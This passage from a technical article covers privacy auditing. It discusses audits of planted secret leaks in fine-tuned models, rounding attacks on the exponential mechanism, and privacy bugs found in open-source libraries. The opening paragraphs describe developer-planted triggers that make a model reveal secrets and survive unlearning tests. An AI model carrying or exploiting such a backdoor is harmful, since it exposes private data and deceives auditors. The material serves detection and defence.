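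LiRA detected the secrets in all of these fine-tuned models, but it did no better than chance when the leak was in the software serving an unchanged model. Every audit in the comparison missed at least one planted leak. Checks on deletion also failed. Two unlearning methods ran until a standard test indicated that the secret was forgotten, but the trigger still produced it in 81% to 100% of attempts.

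Only someone who controls the training or the serving software can create these leaks, so they matter most when an auditor is checking a developer who may be dishonest. The extraction bound applies to these leaks only if the guarantee covers every part of the system that uses the private records.

### Faults in the arithmetic

An implementation can also break the guarantee even when the proof is correct. *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* describes two attacks on a simple implementation of the exponential mechanism. Both use a utility function with the correct sensitivity, so checking the sensitivity would not detect them.

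The first attack uses numbers so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Suppose ε = 1 and there are 100 possible outcomes. If Alice's record is in the data, the first outcome has a utility of −1,490 and the others have −1,491. If her record is absent, all 100 outcomes have −1,490. Standard arithmetic stores e^−745 as a tiny positive number but rounds e^−745.5 to zero. With Alice's record, the program therefore always chooses the first outcome, which it should choose only 1.6% of the time. If it chooses any other outcome, her record is certainly absent. A model's summed loss over a few thousand records can easily produce utilities of this size.

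Rejecting zero weights doesn't solve the problem. When a computer adds a very small number to a very large one, rounding can leave the large number unchanged. In the second attack, Alice's record raises the largest weight slightly and lowers many small ones, which then no longer affect the sum. The program always chooses the first outcome if her record is present, but only about half the time if it is absent.

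The remedy is to use weights that a computer can store exactly. For example, the developer can multiply a candidate's weight by 15/16 for each one-point drop in its utility. Every power of 15/16 is a whole number divided by a power of two, so it has a finite binary form. With a sensitivity of 1, the guarantee is ε = 2 · ln(16/15), or about 0.13. The paper states its guarantees in powers of two, and multiplying by ln 2 converts them to the usual ε.

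The program also has to reserve enough digits for the largest possible sum, using public limits on the scores. It rounds fractional scores up or down at random. To avoid division, which could bring rounding errors back, it draws a random number below the first power of two above the total weight and tries again if the number exceeds that weight. The number of attempts can affect the running time and so reveal something about the total. The program can reduce this leak by making a fixed minimum number of attempts on every run.

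### Bugs in privacy libraries

Most developers use a library instead of writing the mechanism themselves. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every private step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but forces those steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything outside the private steps should be identical across the two runs, and the inputs to each private step should differ by no more than the stated sensitivity. This method needs far fewer runs than a statistical attack and shows which step is at fault.

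Two of the bugs involved the exponential mechanism. The JAM algorithm in the Private-PGM library scores each candidate by the difference between two errors. Changing one record can move each error by 2, in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4. The original research code used 4, but the library used a smaller value. With a value of 2, for example, a stated ε of 1 would actually guarantee only ε = 2.

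In the Synthcity library, the draw was private, but the program then decided what to do next using the winner's exact score, which was computed from the private data and had no privacy protection.

Other faults were in the code around the private steps:

| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limited extreme values in the data, then used the original data by mistake |
| Diffprivlib | Took the list of possible labels from the private records, so a rare label revealed that someone had it |
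| MOSTLY AI | Ran two private steps on the same column but counted the privacy loss of only one |
| Opacus | Used the exact number of training records in DP-SGD, although add/remove adjacency treats that number as private |

The Opacus fault matters mainly for small datasets. The tool found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, but Cebere and colleagues warn that this does not prove there are none. They tested only some datasets and program paths, and they stopped at the first bug in each implementation.
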